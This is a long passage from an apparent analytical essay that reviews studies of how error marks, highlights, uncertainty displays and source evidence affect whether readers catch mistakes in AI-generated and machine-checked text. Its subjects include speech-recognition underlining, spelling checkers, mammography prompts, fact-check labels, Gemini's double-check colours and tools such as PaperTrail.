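Some errors will have no mark, however well a display ranks its marks. Researchers often worry that readers take unmarked text as verified and miss these errors. In the Eiffel Tower passage, the wrong date "1950" is unmarked, and a reader could miss it in two ways. The reader might give all their attention to the marked "1899" and "wrought iron" and never check "1950". Or the reader might think 1950 seems late, see no mark on it, and decide that it must be right.

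These two explanations, distraction and reassurance, call for different remedies. A notice that unmarked text may be wrong could help readers who take a missing mark as a sign that the text is correct, but it would do little for readers who aren't thinking about the unmarked text.

To find out whether either happens, researchers need to measure how often readers catch unmarked errors in text that has marks elsewhere, and how often they catch the same errors in text with no marks at all. Studies of AI-generated text have rarely reported these rates, and the Accenture article doesn't. The best evidence comes from older research on dictation, spelling checkers, mammograms and news headlines.

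### Underlined words in dictated text

The experiment most similar to marking AI text is in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008). Sixteen people read paragraphs of about 20 words and dictated them to a speech recogniser, which had an error rate of 8.5%. The software then hid the original and showed what it had recognised. Participants clicked on each error they saw, and the software corrected it instantly, so the recorded time covered only the search for errors.

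Each person did 20 paragraphs with plain text and 20 with red underlining, which grew more intense as the recogniser's confidence fell. The software also underlined gaps where it might have dropped a word. When the recogniser's confidence was above 0.9, the line was almost too pale to see, so Vertanen and Kristensson counted errors at that level as not underlined.

| Errors found | Plain text | With underlining |
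|---|---|---|
| Errors that the software underlined | 81% | 92% |
| Errors that it didn't underline | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

Underlining helped people find the errors it covered (p = 0.001), but they found fewer of the errors that weren't underlined (p = 0.085). That drop was not statistically significant, and with only 16 participants the experiment can't rule out chance, though the abstract presents the drop as a finding.

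Vertanen and Kristensson think it plausible that participants trusted the underlining and stopped actively checking the other words. The underlining could have distracted them, reassured them or both. There was no sign that participants rushed through the unmarked text, since they took about as long per paragraph with underlining (9.7 seconds) as without it (9.0). They didn't click on everything underlined, and they made slightly fewer wrong clicks than with plain text.

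The shortness of the text would make the loss smaller than in a long AI answer, because twenty words are easy to read in full, while a reader of a thousand-word answer has much more unmarked text to skip. But the participants had just read the correct wording, which would make the loss larger. It let them find over 80% of the errors without help, whereas people reading about an unfamiliar subject catch far fewer false statements unaided, so their detection rate has less room to fall.

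The error rate probably matters too. Vertanen and Kristensson suspect that underlining becomes useless when a recogniser makes so many mistakes that people check every word anyway. They cite an earlier study with a 25% error rate, in which confidence marks did not change how fast people corrected the text. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) describes the early evidence from automatic speech recognition (ASR) as pointing to unreliable confidence scores or limited benefits for users.

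### Good spellers with a spelling checker

Dennis Galletta and his colleagues ran a similar test with the spelling and grammar checker in Microsoft Word 2003. They asked 65 students to edit a business letter, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out"), and five correct passages that it flagged by mistake. The team divided the students into stronger and weaker halves by their scores on standardised verbal tests.

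With the checker off, the stronger students were much better than the weaker students at finding the errors it misses. With it on, the stronger students left about twice as many of those errors in the letter and did no better than the weaker students. The weaker students also did worse with the checker on, but their performance fell by less.

Galletta's team thinks the stronger students stopped looking for errors. This is plausible, but the results would look the same if students had hesitated over an error like "role-out" and left it unchanged because it had no wavy line under it.

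The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that, among the 33 undergraduates, stronger students averaged 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, while weaker students averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it. These totals don't show how many unmarked errors students missed, because they also seem to include correct text that students spoiled by following a false alarm. Both averages with the checker exceed the 15 test items in the letter, so the count presumably included mistakes that students added.

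People had used spelling checkers for years before this experiment and knew that they caught most ordinary misspellings. A new hallucination detector has no such reputation, so readers may be warier of it, at least at first. The result is still a warning for experts who review AI drafts, because the spelling checker did the most harm to students who could have found the errors themselves.

### Cancers that the software didn't prompt

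The largest losses in accuracy on unmarked errors come from breast screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that might show cancer, and a film reader decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what film readers do when CAD misses a cancer.

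The research team chose 60 cases, half of them cancers, and deliberately included many that the software had got wrong. Twenty film readers from British screening centres judged the cases with the software's prompts. These readers missed so many cancers that the team asked 19 other film readers to judge the same cases without the software.

| Software's output | Number of cancers | Called back, with software | Called back, without software |
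|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Prompts only in other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| No prompts | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Film readers who had the software called back fewer than half as many of the cancers without prompts as readers who did not have it. Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see, so six experienced film readers went over them again, knowing where each one was. After Alberdi and colleagues set aside six cancers that were probably invisible, readers with the software called back 33% of the remaining cancers without prompts and readers without it called back 54%, a difference that was still highly significant.

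Part of this difference may have come from differences between the two groups of film readers rather than from the prompts. The team couldn't assign readers to the groups at random, because it planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The group with the software called back fewer healthy patients and also fewer of the patients whose cancers were correctly prompted. The prompts should have helped with those cancers. Neither difference was significant overall, but together they suggest that this group was more reluctant to call anyone back. That reluctance wouldn't explain why the gap was widest for cases without prompts.

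The gap was 25 percentage points for cancers with no prompts at all and 13 points for cancers with prompts elsewhere. This fits reassurance better than distraction, because prompts in the wrong place give people somewhere else to look and should have done the most damage if distraction were the main problem. However, an image without prompts may also lead people to search less thoroughly. The comparison is rough because it rests on 20 cancers that differed in difficulty.

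Alberdi and colleagues think some film readers may have ended their search early, while others may have seen an abnormality and judged it harmless because there was no prompt. Readers were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the prompts. Those who followed this instruction had already had a chance to see the cancer, which makes the second possibility more likely.

Reassurance can also improve decisions. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed an earlier trial in which 50 practitioners saw 180 cases both with and without the software. Overall, the prompts had no significant effect on accuracy. But practitioners who were unsure about a healthy patient without the software tended to decide better with it, probably because the absence of prompts helped them dismiss a mistaken suspicion.

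Relaxing was reasonable in that trial, because only one or two of the 15 to 25 cancers in each set of 60 cases had no prompts, compared with 6 to 11 of the healthy cases. In the later study, the software missed two-thirds of the cancers instead of about a third, and nobody told the film readers. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion as before, and five thought its prompts had been more useful. A hallucination detector could cause the same problem if it worked well on familiar topics and then missed much more on a new one, because readers would have no obvious sign of the change.

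The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to AI answers. A film reader makes one decision about a case, whereas someone reading a long answer has dozens of claims to consider and may not be looking for errors. Also, half of the cases contained cancer, far more than in ordinary screening.

### Headlines without a warning

Research on news headlines provides the clearest evidence that the absence of a mark reassures readers, because participants have to judge every headline and can't skip the unmarked ones. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied how a platform's warnings on some false headlines affect readers' judgments of the headlines without warnings.

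In one study, 5,271 people in the United States rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no labels. The other saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had used, on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the labels lowered the average rating of labelled false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. They also raised the average rating of unlabelled false headlines from 0.220 to 0.229, and of true headlines from 0.530 to 0.542.

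This increase for unlabelled headlines is the implied truth effect. It was statistically clear but tiny, about a third the size of the warning's effect. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing label meant, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the headline. About half correctly said that nobody had checked it yet.

The second study used a more conspicuous warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Its 1,568 participants indicated which of 32 headlines, half of them false, they would consider sharing. A control group saw no stamps. A second group saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third group saw the same stamps plus "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The instructions explained the stamps and said that fact-checkers had covered 75% of the headlines.

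When no headlines were stamped, participants would have considered sharing 29.8% of the false ones. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, this share was 16.1% for false headlines with a stamp and 36.2% for false headlines without one. True headlines had no stamps in that group, and the share participants would have considered sharing rose from 40.9% to 44.5%.

Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. The odds that a participant would share an unstamped headline were about 20% lower than in the control group. Pennycook and colleagues had predicted that the effect would disappear, because "TRUE" stamps make it clear that nobody has checked the unstamped headlines.

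In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, each participant saw 20 unstamped headlines, and 16 of them were true. An unstamped headline was therefore 80% likely to be true, compared with 50% for all headlines in the study. Participants were right to trust unstamped headlines more, and the harm came from the four that were false. In the group that also saw "TRUE" stamps, only eight headlines were unstamped and four of those were true, so an unstamped headline was 50% likely to be true.

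As in the 200-claim example, a missing mark justified somewhat more trust, but not complete trust.

A missing mark could reassure readers less in an AI answer than on a headline. Each headline stands alone, but the sentences of an answer come from the same model, so a mark on one may make readers doubt its neighbours. However, most detectors score the whole text, so a missing mark means that the detector found nothing suspicious. Readers therefore have a better reason to trust an unmarked sentence than an unmarked headline that nobody has checked.

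### When marks do more harm than good

Marks can help readers catch marked errors while making them miss more of the others, so the overall result depends on how many errors the detector marks. Let *r* be the detector's recall, *f* the share of marked errors that readers catch, *u* the share of unmarked errors they catch, and *c* the share they would catch in text with no marks at all. With marks, readers catch *rf* + (1 − *r*)*u* of the errors. This is more than *c* only if

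*r* > (*c* − *u*) / (*f* − *u*).

Suppose readers catch half of all errors in a text without marks, but when some errors are marked, they catch 80% of the marked ones and 35% of the rest. Marks then help readers catch more errors only if the detector's recall, the share of errors it marks, is above 0.15 / 0.45, or one third. In a text with 20 errors, readers without marks catch 10. A detector with a recall of 0.6 marks 12 of the errors, and readers catch 9.6 of those and 2.8 of the other 8, for a total of 12.4. With a recall of 0.2, it marks 4, and readers catch 3.2 of those and 5.6 of the other 16, for a total of 8.8, which is fewer than they catch without marks.

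The more readers neglect unmarked text, the better the detector has to be.

| Unmarked errors that readers catch | Recall needed for marks to help |
|---|---|
| 50% (no neglect) | Any |
| 35% | 33% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 0% (complete neglect) | 62.5% |

The probes that Obeso and colleagues tested had recall between 58% and 72%. On these assumptions, marks from such a detector would help readers who only slightly neglect unmarked text, but might not help those who ignore it completely.

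Readers who are good at finding errors without marks also need a better detector. If they would catch 65% of errors without marks instead of 50%, and with marks they still catch 80% of marked errors and 35% of unmarked ones, the detector must mark two-thirds of errors, rather than one-third, for them to catch as many as they would without it. This may be why the checker in Word hurt students with strong verbal skills the most.

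In the dictation experiment, the measured values were *c* = 0.81, *f* = 0.92 and *u* = 0.71, so the required recall was about 48%. The averages imply that the software underlined roughly 62% of the errors, which fits the small overall gain from 81% to 84%. "FALSE" stamps cut the sharing of stamped false headlines by 13.7 percentage points and raised the sharing of unstamped ones by 6.4 points. Stamping more than about 32% of false headlines would therefore reduce their overall sharing, and 75% were stamped in the experiment.

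These calculations treat the catch rates as fixed, but the rates probably change with the detector. Readers who know that a detector misses most errors should pay more attention to unmarked text, which raises *u* and makes harm less likely. In the mammogram study, however, the software's recall fell by about half and at least some of the film readers didn't notice, so they had no reason to become more careful.

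The formula also assumes that marked and unmarked errors are equally hard to find. A detector may mostly mark errors that readers would have spotted anyway. Suppose that without marks, readers would catch 70% of the 12 marked errors but only 20% of the 8 unmarked ones, which is still 10 in total. If the marks raise the first rate to 80% and lower the second to 14%, readers catch only 10.7, so most of the gain disappears.

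Some errors are also more serious than others. If each unmarked error does twice as much damage as a marked one, the required recall in the original example rises from a third to a half.

### Marks on text that seems right

Some displays mark supported text, with or without also marking suspect text. When text marked as supported is wrong, the mark can mislead readers more than having no mark would.

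In *HoT*, the study of highlighted supporting facts, the language model that writes the answer also tags key facts in the question and the matching phrases in its own reasoning. The interface gives each matching pair the same colour. The colour shows where a phrase came from, but it doesn't mean that anyone has checked the conclusion. A model can copy every number correctly and then divide where it should have multiplied.

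In the experiment, 63 students each judged whether 10 answers to arithmetic or reading questions were correct, with up to two minutes per answer. They saw either highlighted answers or the same kind of answers without colours. Half the answers in the pool were correct.

| | Highlighted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |
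| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

Highlights made students faster and better at recognising correct answers, but much worse at recognising wrong ones. They accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28% without. Individual results varied widely. If the two groups were about the same size, chance probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy on wrong answers, but it could easily explain the improvement on correct ones.

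The researchers estimate that highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. Based on their figures, this holds when more than about 75% of the answers are correct. If 90 out of 100 answers are correct, students would judge about 81 or 82 correctly with highlights and 78 without. But they would catch only 5 or 6 of the 10 wrong answers with highlights, compared with 7 without, so highlights would be worse for people who check answers mainly to find the wrong ones.

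Highlights seem less risky when they show people where to look in a source document. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints to analyse. Students whose documents had AI-generated highlights finished about 30% faster than those without AI help and did no worse on any of the study's quality measures. Adding a one-sentence AI summary to the highlights reduced the time saved.

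Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier study of two legally trained employees who reviewed AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words in each complaint that had most influenced the summary cut their average review time from 148 to 83 seconds and increased their trust in the summaries. Faster reviewing is useful if reviewers still find as many errors, but a study of two people provides little evidence about that. Because these highlights were on the complaints, neither study shows what happens when a generated statement looks supported but is false.

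### Google's double-check feature

Google built a display with both positive and negative marks into its Gemini chatbot. According to Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, users could open a menu under an answer and ask Gemini to compare its statements with Google Search results. The colours had these meanings:

- **Green:** Search found content that was probably similar to the statement.
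- **Orange:** Search found content that was probably different, or found nothing relevant.
- **No colour:** there wasn't enough information to evaluate the statement, or it wasn't meant to convey a fact.

Users could click a coloured statement to see what Search had found, with a link where available. The feature skipped some content, including code and tables.

Under Google's definition, uncoloured text in Gemini may contain a factual claim that Gemini could not check, so the lack of colour is no reason to trust the claim more, even if readers find it reassuring. Greetings and opinions are also left uncoloured, so readers have to work out which uncoloured sentences still need checking. The line between uncoloured and orange text is also unclear, because uncoloured text includes statements without enough information to check, while orange includes statements for which Search found nothing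 relevant.

Green was weaker evidence than it looked, because it meant that similar content existed online, as it does for a popular myth. The linked page also wasn't necessarily the one Gemini had used to write the answer. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a page of design examples, mentions a pop-up that explained the colours. Neither company's page gives evidence on whether users understood the colours.

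Google appears to have withdrawn the double-check feature. A later version of the help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, still explains how to find links to sources, but it no longer has a section on double-checking or mentions it in the title. A search found no announcement from Google, so the withdrawal is an inference from the two versions of the page.

### Changing what a missing mark means

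One remedy is to mark every span, so that there is no unmarked text to misread. The IBM employees in the study by Do and colleagues liked having every phrase coloured. In the car experiment, adding green marks to red ones made little difference to accuracy. But neither study counted how often people accepted false statements marked green. The results on supporting facts suggest that they might accept more of them.

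Graded colours could reduce this danger for errors that score just below the threshold, such as "1950" in the Eiffel Tower passage. They wouldn't help with an error that the detector scores as safe, because it would get the same green as a true statement.

Another option is to mark supported text too, and leave text unmarked only when the detector couldn't check it. This worked when Pennycook and colleagues tested it on headlines. But their "TRUE" stamps were always correct, because they came from human fact-checkers and appeared only on true stories. A detector will sometimes mark text as supported when it isn't.

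Suppose the detector labels the 170 unmarked claims in the 200-claim example. It marks 120 as supported, of which 3 are wrong, and 50 as "not checked", of which 5 are wrong. The unchecked claims have a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as any claim before the marks appeared, so readers know to check them as carefully as plain text. The supported claims have a 2.5% chance of being wrong. Readers will probably catch more of the 5 errors among the unchecked claims and fewer of the 3 among the supported ones. The display is worth having only if the extra errors caught outnumber the extra errors missed, and the experiment on headlines can't show whether they do.

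A visible "not checked" label would also distinguish unchecked facts from sentences that contain nothing to check, both of which Gemini left unmarked. But the labels would add clutter, and a detector that can't verify most of a text would add so many that readers may learn to ignore them.

The easiest remedy is to tell readers how much the detector misses. None of the four experiments on unmarked errors compared people who had this information with people who didn't. Dixon and colleagues' students who knew that their alarm missed failures made up for it, but they had feedback after every trial, which readers usually lack. Pennycook and colleagues told people in their second study that fact-checkers had covered only 75% of the headlines, but the implied truth effect still appeared and was larger than in the first study, though the stamps were also more noticeable.

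The wording of a warning about missed errors could matter as much as the number in it. For the 200-claim text, a designer could write that the detector misses 40% of errors or that about 5% of unmarked claims are wrong. Both statements describe the same 8 missed errors, but the first suggests that readers should keep checking, while the second suggests that they can stop. Either figure would usually come from tests on other texts, so it could be badly wrong for the text being read.

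## Whether marks lead readers to check against outside sources

A reader who doubts a sentence can reread it, ask the chatbot again or look the fact up elsewhere. In the car experiment, red marks mostly led people to ask the same tool again, though an outside source is usually a better check. Marks might encourage outside checking by showing readers what to look up. They might also replace it, if readers treat the detector's score as a check already done.

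### Eight medical questions and four displays

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* is the most direct test of whether marks lead readers to check outside sources. Its 192 participants lived in the United States, nearly all had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which got half of them wrong. For example, it wrongly said that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug spironolactone for acne. Each of the model's answers came with links to sources and a Google search panel, and the software logged whether participants used them.

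Four groups of 48 people saw the same answers, but only three groups saw the model's uncertainty. One saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The third saw red shading on uncertain words. Bold figures in the table differ significantly from those for the group that saw no uncertainty.

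| | None | Whole answer | Steps (diagram) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | **73.0%** |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | no significant change | **31.8%** | no significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no significant change | **24.7%** | no significant change |
| Said they relied on the AI's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | **74.3%** | 63.5% |
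| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | **4.09** | **3.96** | 4.16 |

Only the diagram reduced outside checking, and it doesn't mark the text. Shading on words, the only display that does, had no significant effect on clicks or searches. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that marks replace outside checking, and it doesn't show that they encourage it. One participant said that a lot of red made them want to double-check, while others found the shading distracting.

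### Did shading make people accept errors?

Shading uncertain words made participants agree with the AI more often. They accepted 88.6% of its right answers with shading and 82.7% without, which is an improvement, but they also accepted more of its wrong answers (57.3% versus 51.7%), which a warning should reduce. The researchers found no significant interaction, meaning no clear sign that the effect of shading depended on whether the AI was right.

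Readers' acceptance of right and wrong answers rose about equally, and because half the answers were wrong, accuracy hardly changed. If nine answers in ten had been right, the same shift would have raised accuracy by almost five points, though readers would still have accepted more of the errors.

The paper gives two figures for how often people accepted wrong answers when they saw no uncertainty: 51.7% in the text and 47.2% in a table. The text's figure is more plausible because its average with 82.7% is close to the overall agreement rate of 67.4%. The table's figures would be more worrying, since they imply that shading raised agreement by 11 points on wrong answers and 6 on right ones.

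The rise in agreement could also be due to chance. The researchers compared three displays with the control group on about ten outcomes, which makes about thirty comparisons. Even if the displays had no effect, one or two of these would be expected to reach significance at the 5% level. The drop in checking with the diagram is more convincing, because clicks, searches and participants' own reports all indicate less checking.

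If the rise is real, the researchers think word-level scores give readers "local reassurance". Most words in a shaded answer have little or no colour, so the answer may look mostly sound. This would be the same effect as with unstamped headlines, though the experiment didn't test it.

### Why the diagram reduced checking

The researchers suggest that the diagram showed the AI's uncertainty clearly enough for people to judge the answer without looking anything up. Participants' comments partly support this. Twelve people who saw the diagram gave reasons for not verifying answers, compared with five who saw the whole-answer score and four who saw shaded words. But some of the reasons, such as simply trusting the AI, don't support the researchers' explanation.

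If the diagram had helped people judge reliability, they should have stopped checking mainly when the AI was right. The paper's table gives link clicks separately for right and wrong answers:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 39.3 | 85.1 |
| Diagram | 20.2 | 36.6 |

People who were shown no uncertainty already clicked about twice as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The diagram cut clicks by 49% on right answers and 57% on wrong ones, so it reduced useful checks at least as much as unnecessary ones.

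These figures need some caution, because the text of the paper gives 11.8% and 20.4% for the diagram group. The table probably counts clicks per hundred questions, while the lower figures in the text are the share of questions on which people clicked at all. The paper describes clicking as a yes-or-no measure, but the confidence interval around the table's 85.1 runs up to 103.3, and a share can't exceed 100%. The headline figures of 55.7% and 31.8% look like counts too, since they are close to the averages of the table's figures. The text also reports no significant difference between right and wrong answers in the group that saw no uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with the large gap in the table.

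Whichever figures are right, the drop in clicks didn't lead people to accept more errors. The diagram group accepted 51.9% of the wrong answers, almost the same share as the group that was shown no uncertainty information. The diagram may have made up for the missing checks, or the checks may not have helped much. Some links were broken or irrelevant. One source listed under the spironolactone answer was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", which reveals the error to anyone who knows that "off-label" means unapproved, but the other titles under that answer didn't hint at it. One participant who reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions right.

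The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused any of these differences, because the displays also differed in how they estimated uncertainty and how they drew it. The shading came from token probabilities, and the bar and the diagram from scores the model gave itself. The researchers defend this as realistic, since methods for scoring words and arguments do differ in practice, and it does make the experiment a fair comparison of three products. To isolate the level of detail, an experimenter could take one set of scores, average them over words, sentences or the whole answer, and show them all in the same colours.

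The diagram also laid out the arguments for and against the answer, as well as showing uncertainty. It may therefore have worked as an explanation, and people may have stopped checking because the answer now seemed well argued. The groups didn't differ significantly in how long they took, which suggests that the diagram group spent the time it saved on links studying the diagram. Testing a version without the scores would show whether displaying uncertainty affected how much people checked.

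### Were the scores too confident to help?

None of the displays made people more accurate. The researchers offer two explanations: the questions were hard, and language models tend to be overconfident when they are wrong.

Overconfidence doesn't explain the result for the whole-answer bar very well. The researchers cite other work for that explanation, and the scores participants saw were fairly good. The four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. Someone who reversed every answer with a score of 50% or more would have got five of those seven questions right without any medical knowledge.

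The group that saw these scores got 62% of the eight questions right, slightly less than the group that saw none. Either people didn't know how to interpret the scores or they didn't trust them. One complained of not understanding "how the certainty was determined". Another sensibly searched hard for evidence when the score was around 50%, but most of the wrong answers had higher scores than that. Because there were only eight questions, the scores may have been unusually good by luck. Still, better scores alone might not have helped these readers much.

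### Passages, explanations or the whole article

An interface can put evidence next to an answer so that readers don't have to look for it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this. They gave 162 people tables of facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. Participants judged whether each of 15 answers was correct. The team had planted errors in about 30% of them. For example, one table placed a Scottish study of capercaillie, a kind of grouse, in Alberta, Canada.

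A third of the participants could open the whole article. Another third saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The rest saw an explanation written by an AI.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
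| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The figures in the first two rows are estimates based on the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The paper shows the share of wrong answers caught only in a chart, but it confirms that people with explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either other group.

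The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, because people with explanations accepted nearly every right answer, which made up for most of the errors they missed. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and these rates had stayed the same, the explanation group would have been the most accurate, at about 95%, while still missing most of the errors. Its members were also as sure of their judgements as the other groups were.

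The explanations in this experiment were probably worse than they had to be. The team told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but told that AI to "justify why this answer is appropriate". It sometimes objected anyway, and the team kept those objections. So the result shows what happens when people think they are reading a check but are mostly reading a defence of the answer. An AI told to look for errors might do much better, and so might one that argues for and against an answer, which Irons and colleagues suggest testing.

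People who saw passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, perhaps because the software hadn't picked the paragraph with the evidence. The software searched for words from the AI's answer, so a wrong answer could also lead it to the wrong paragraphs. People with the whole article were the most accurate on answers that combined several facts, such as a list of threats to an animal, but their lead over people with passages wasn't statistically significant.

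The experiment shows how well people judge answers when they look at the evidence. It doesn't show whether they choose to look, because Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had opened too little of the supporting material, and replaced participants who did so repeatedly.

### Evidence one click away

Whether people check the evidence seems to depend partly on how much effort it takes to reach it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier question-answering study in which people opened at least one linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, the evidence was in the same window, in boxes that readers clicked to open.

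The 208 online participants each saw eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. An AI had used two documents, which participants could open, to label each claim true or false and give a percentage for its certainty. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict. Others saw an explanation of the AI's level of certainty, which pointed to places where the documents agreed or conflicted. Participants then decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

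Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether its certainty was high or low. Explanations led people to use the documents less, although people went back to the documents when an explanation seemed inadequate. People who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents.

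The results for certainty fit poorly with the idea that readers check the evidence because a score shows doubt. If they did, the documents should have mattered much more when the AI was unsure. But the score covered the whole verdict, and the documents were short enough to be worth opening every time. In a long answer with dozens of claims, readers can't open everything, so a mark on a particular claim might influence what they choose to open.

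The task also encouraged checking, since participants had nothing to do but evaluate the AI. In a five-person pilot, some focused so much on the documents that they neglected the AI's output. So Warren and colleagues changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Even so, someone who asks a chatbot a question at home has less reason to read two documents.

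Warren and colleagues deliberately left out the names of the sources, but participants still tried to judge how reliable the sources were. An interface that shows a passage next to a mark should probably also show the passage's source.

### Less trust but no more editing

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed link between an answer and its evidence. The software splits a chatbot's answer into claims and matches them with claims from research papers. Readers can select a claim in the answer to see its match and the supporting evidence. Teal cards show claims from the papers that the answer includes, and red cards show relevant ones that it leaves out. The software also flags evidence in the answer that doesn't resemble anything it has retrieved from the papers, and this flag is a kind of suspicion mark.

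The study reports results for 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and the other defending one of the papers against critics. While editing, participants could ask a chatbot questions about the papers. For one draft, the chatbot's answers came with PaperTrail's claims and evidence. For the other, participants could click on a highlighted sentence to see the passage it came from.

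| | Source passages | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft left unchanged (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks on the evidence | 8.3 | 12.5 |

PaperTrail significantly reduced trust (p = 0.015) and usability (p = 0.026). No other differences were significant, including in how much of the draft people left unchanged (p = 0.31). Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour, since people became more sceptical but went on using the AI's text.

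This conclusion is doubtful because the measure of behaviour counts how many words people changed, whatever the reason. An editor who corrected three false numbers in a 300-word draft would score about 0.98, close to the score for changing nothing. An editor who rephrased half the draft but left the false numbers in would score about 0.5. Participants could therefore have caught more errors with PaperTrail without this measure showing it.

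PaperTrail also analysed the chatbot's answers, not the draft that people were editing. To find an error in the draft, a participant had to ask the chatbot about it and examine the claims in the reply, then go back and correct the draft. One participant asked several questions to check facts but made no edits.

Participants had other reasons to leave the text alone. They had about 20 minutes for each task, and the software took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant called the software "excruciatingly slow", and another said the time limit made them rely on the AI more. Over half mentioned the lack of time. People are often short of time in ordinary work too, but they can usually open a source in less than 90 seconds.

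The drop in trust isn't clearly an improvement either. A short answer has to leave out most of what four papers contain, so it can produce many red cards even if it has no errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested how well their software extracts claims, but that doesn't show how often its warnings were justified. The study also compared only two ways of showing evidence, so it doesn't show whether either was better than showing none.

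### What belongs beside a mark

No experiment described here kept the marks and text the same while varying whether readers saw a source passage, an explanation or nothing beside the marks. Irons and colleagues used no suspicion marks, and Warren and colleagues scored only the overall verdict. PaperTrail flagged unsupported material, but everyone had source passages in the comparison condition.

Other studies combined marks with evidence but did not test the effect of combining them. The first IBM experiment and the QE4PE translation study gave all participants the source text, and the *U-Lens* experiment required all participants to make five checks.

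The results from Irons and colleagues still allow a rough estimate. In the 200-claim example, 40% of the marked claims are wrong, not far from the 30% in their experiment. Suppose a reader checks all 30 marked claims and does as well as their participants did.

| Beside each mark | Time for 30 claims | Errors caught, out of 12 | Correct claims rejected, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 23 minutes | 8.8 | 1.6 |
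| Three passages | 17 minutes | 9.7 | 2.9 |
| AI explanation | 13 minutes | 4.9 | 0.3 |

A reader given an explanation instead of passages saves four minutes but misses almost five more errors. Passages also reduce the time spent on false alarms. At 33 seconds each, the 18 false alarms take 10 minutes to check, instead of the 54 minutes in the earlier estimate. This assumes that a reliable document covers the claim and that the software finds the right part of it, which is realistic for a contract summary but often not for a general question to a chatbot.

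The case against explanations is weaker than it looks in the table, because the explanations tested mostly defended the AI's answers. But even with sources still available, people used the documents less when Warren and colleagues gave them explanations, and clicked fewer links when *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* laid out the AI's arguments in a diagram. An account of the AI's reasoning seems to satisfy readers enough that they look at less of the evidence, whether or not the reasoning is sound. An explanation that tells readers what to look for in a source, as U-Lens was meant to do, might avoid this, though no study has compared the two kinds.

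Showing a source passage beside each mark would not help readers catch the 8 unmarked errors in the example. It could make those errors harder to catch if readers assume that the software offers evidence wherever they need it. An interface could let readers open a source passage for any claim and use marks only to suggest where to start. Someone who thought the unmarked "1950" in the Eiffel Tower passage seemed too late could then check it as easily as the marked "1899".
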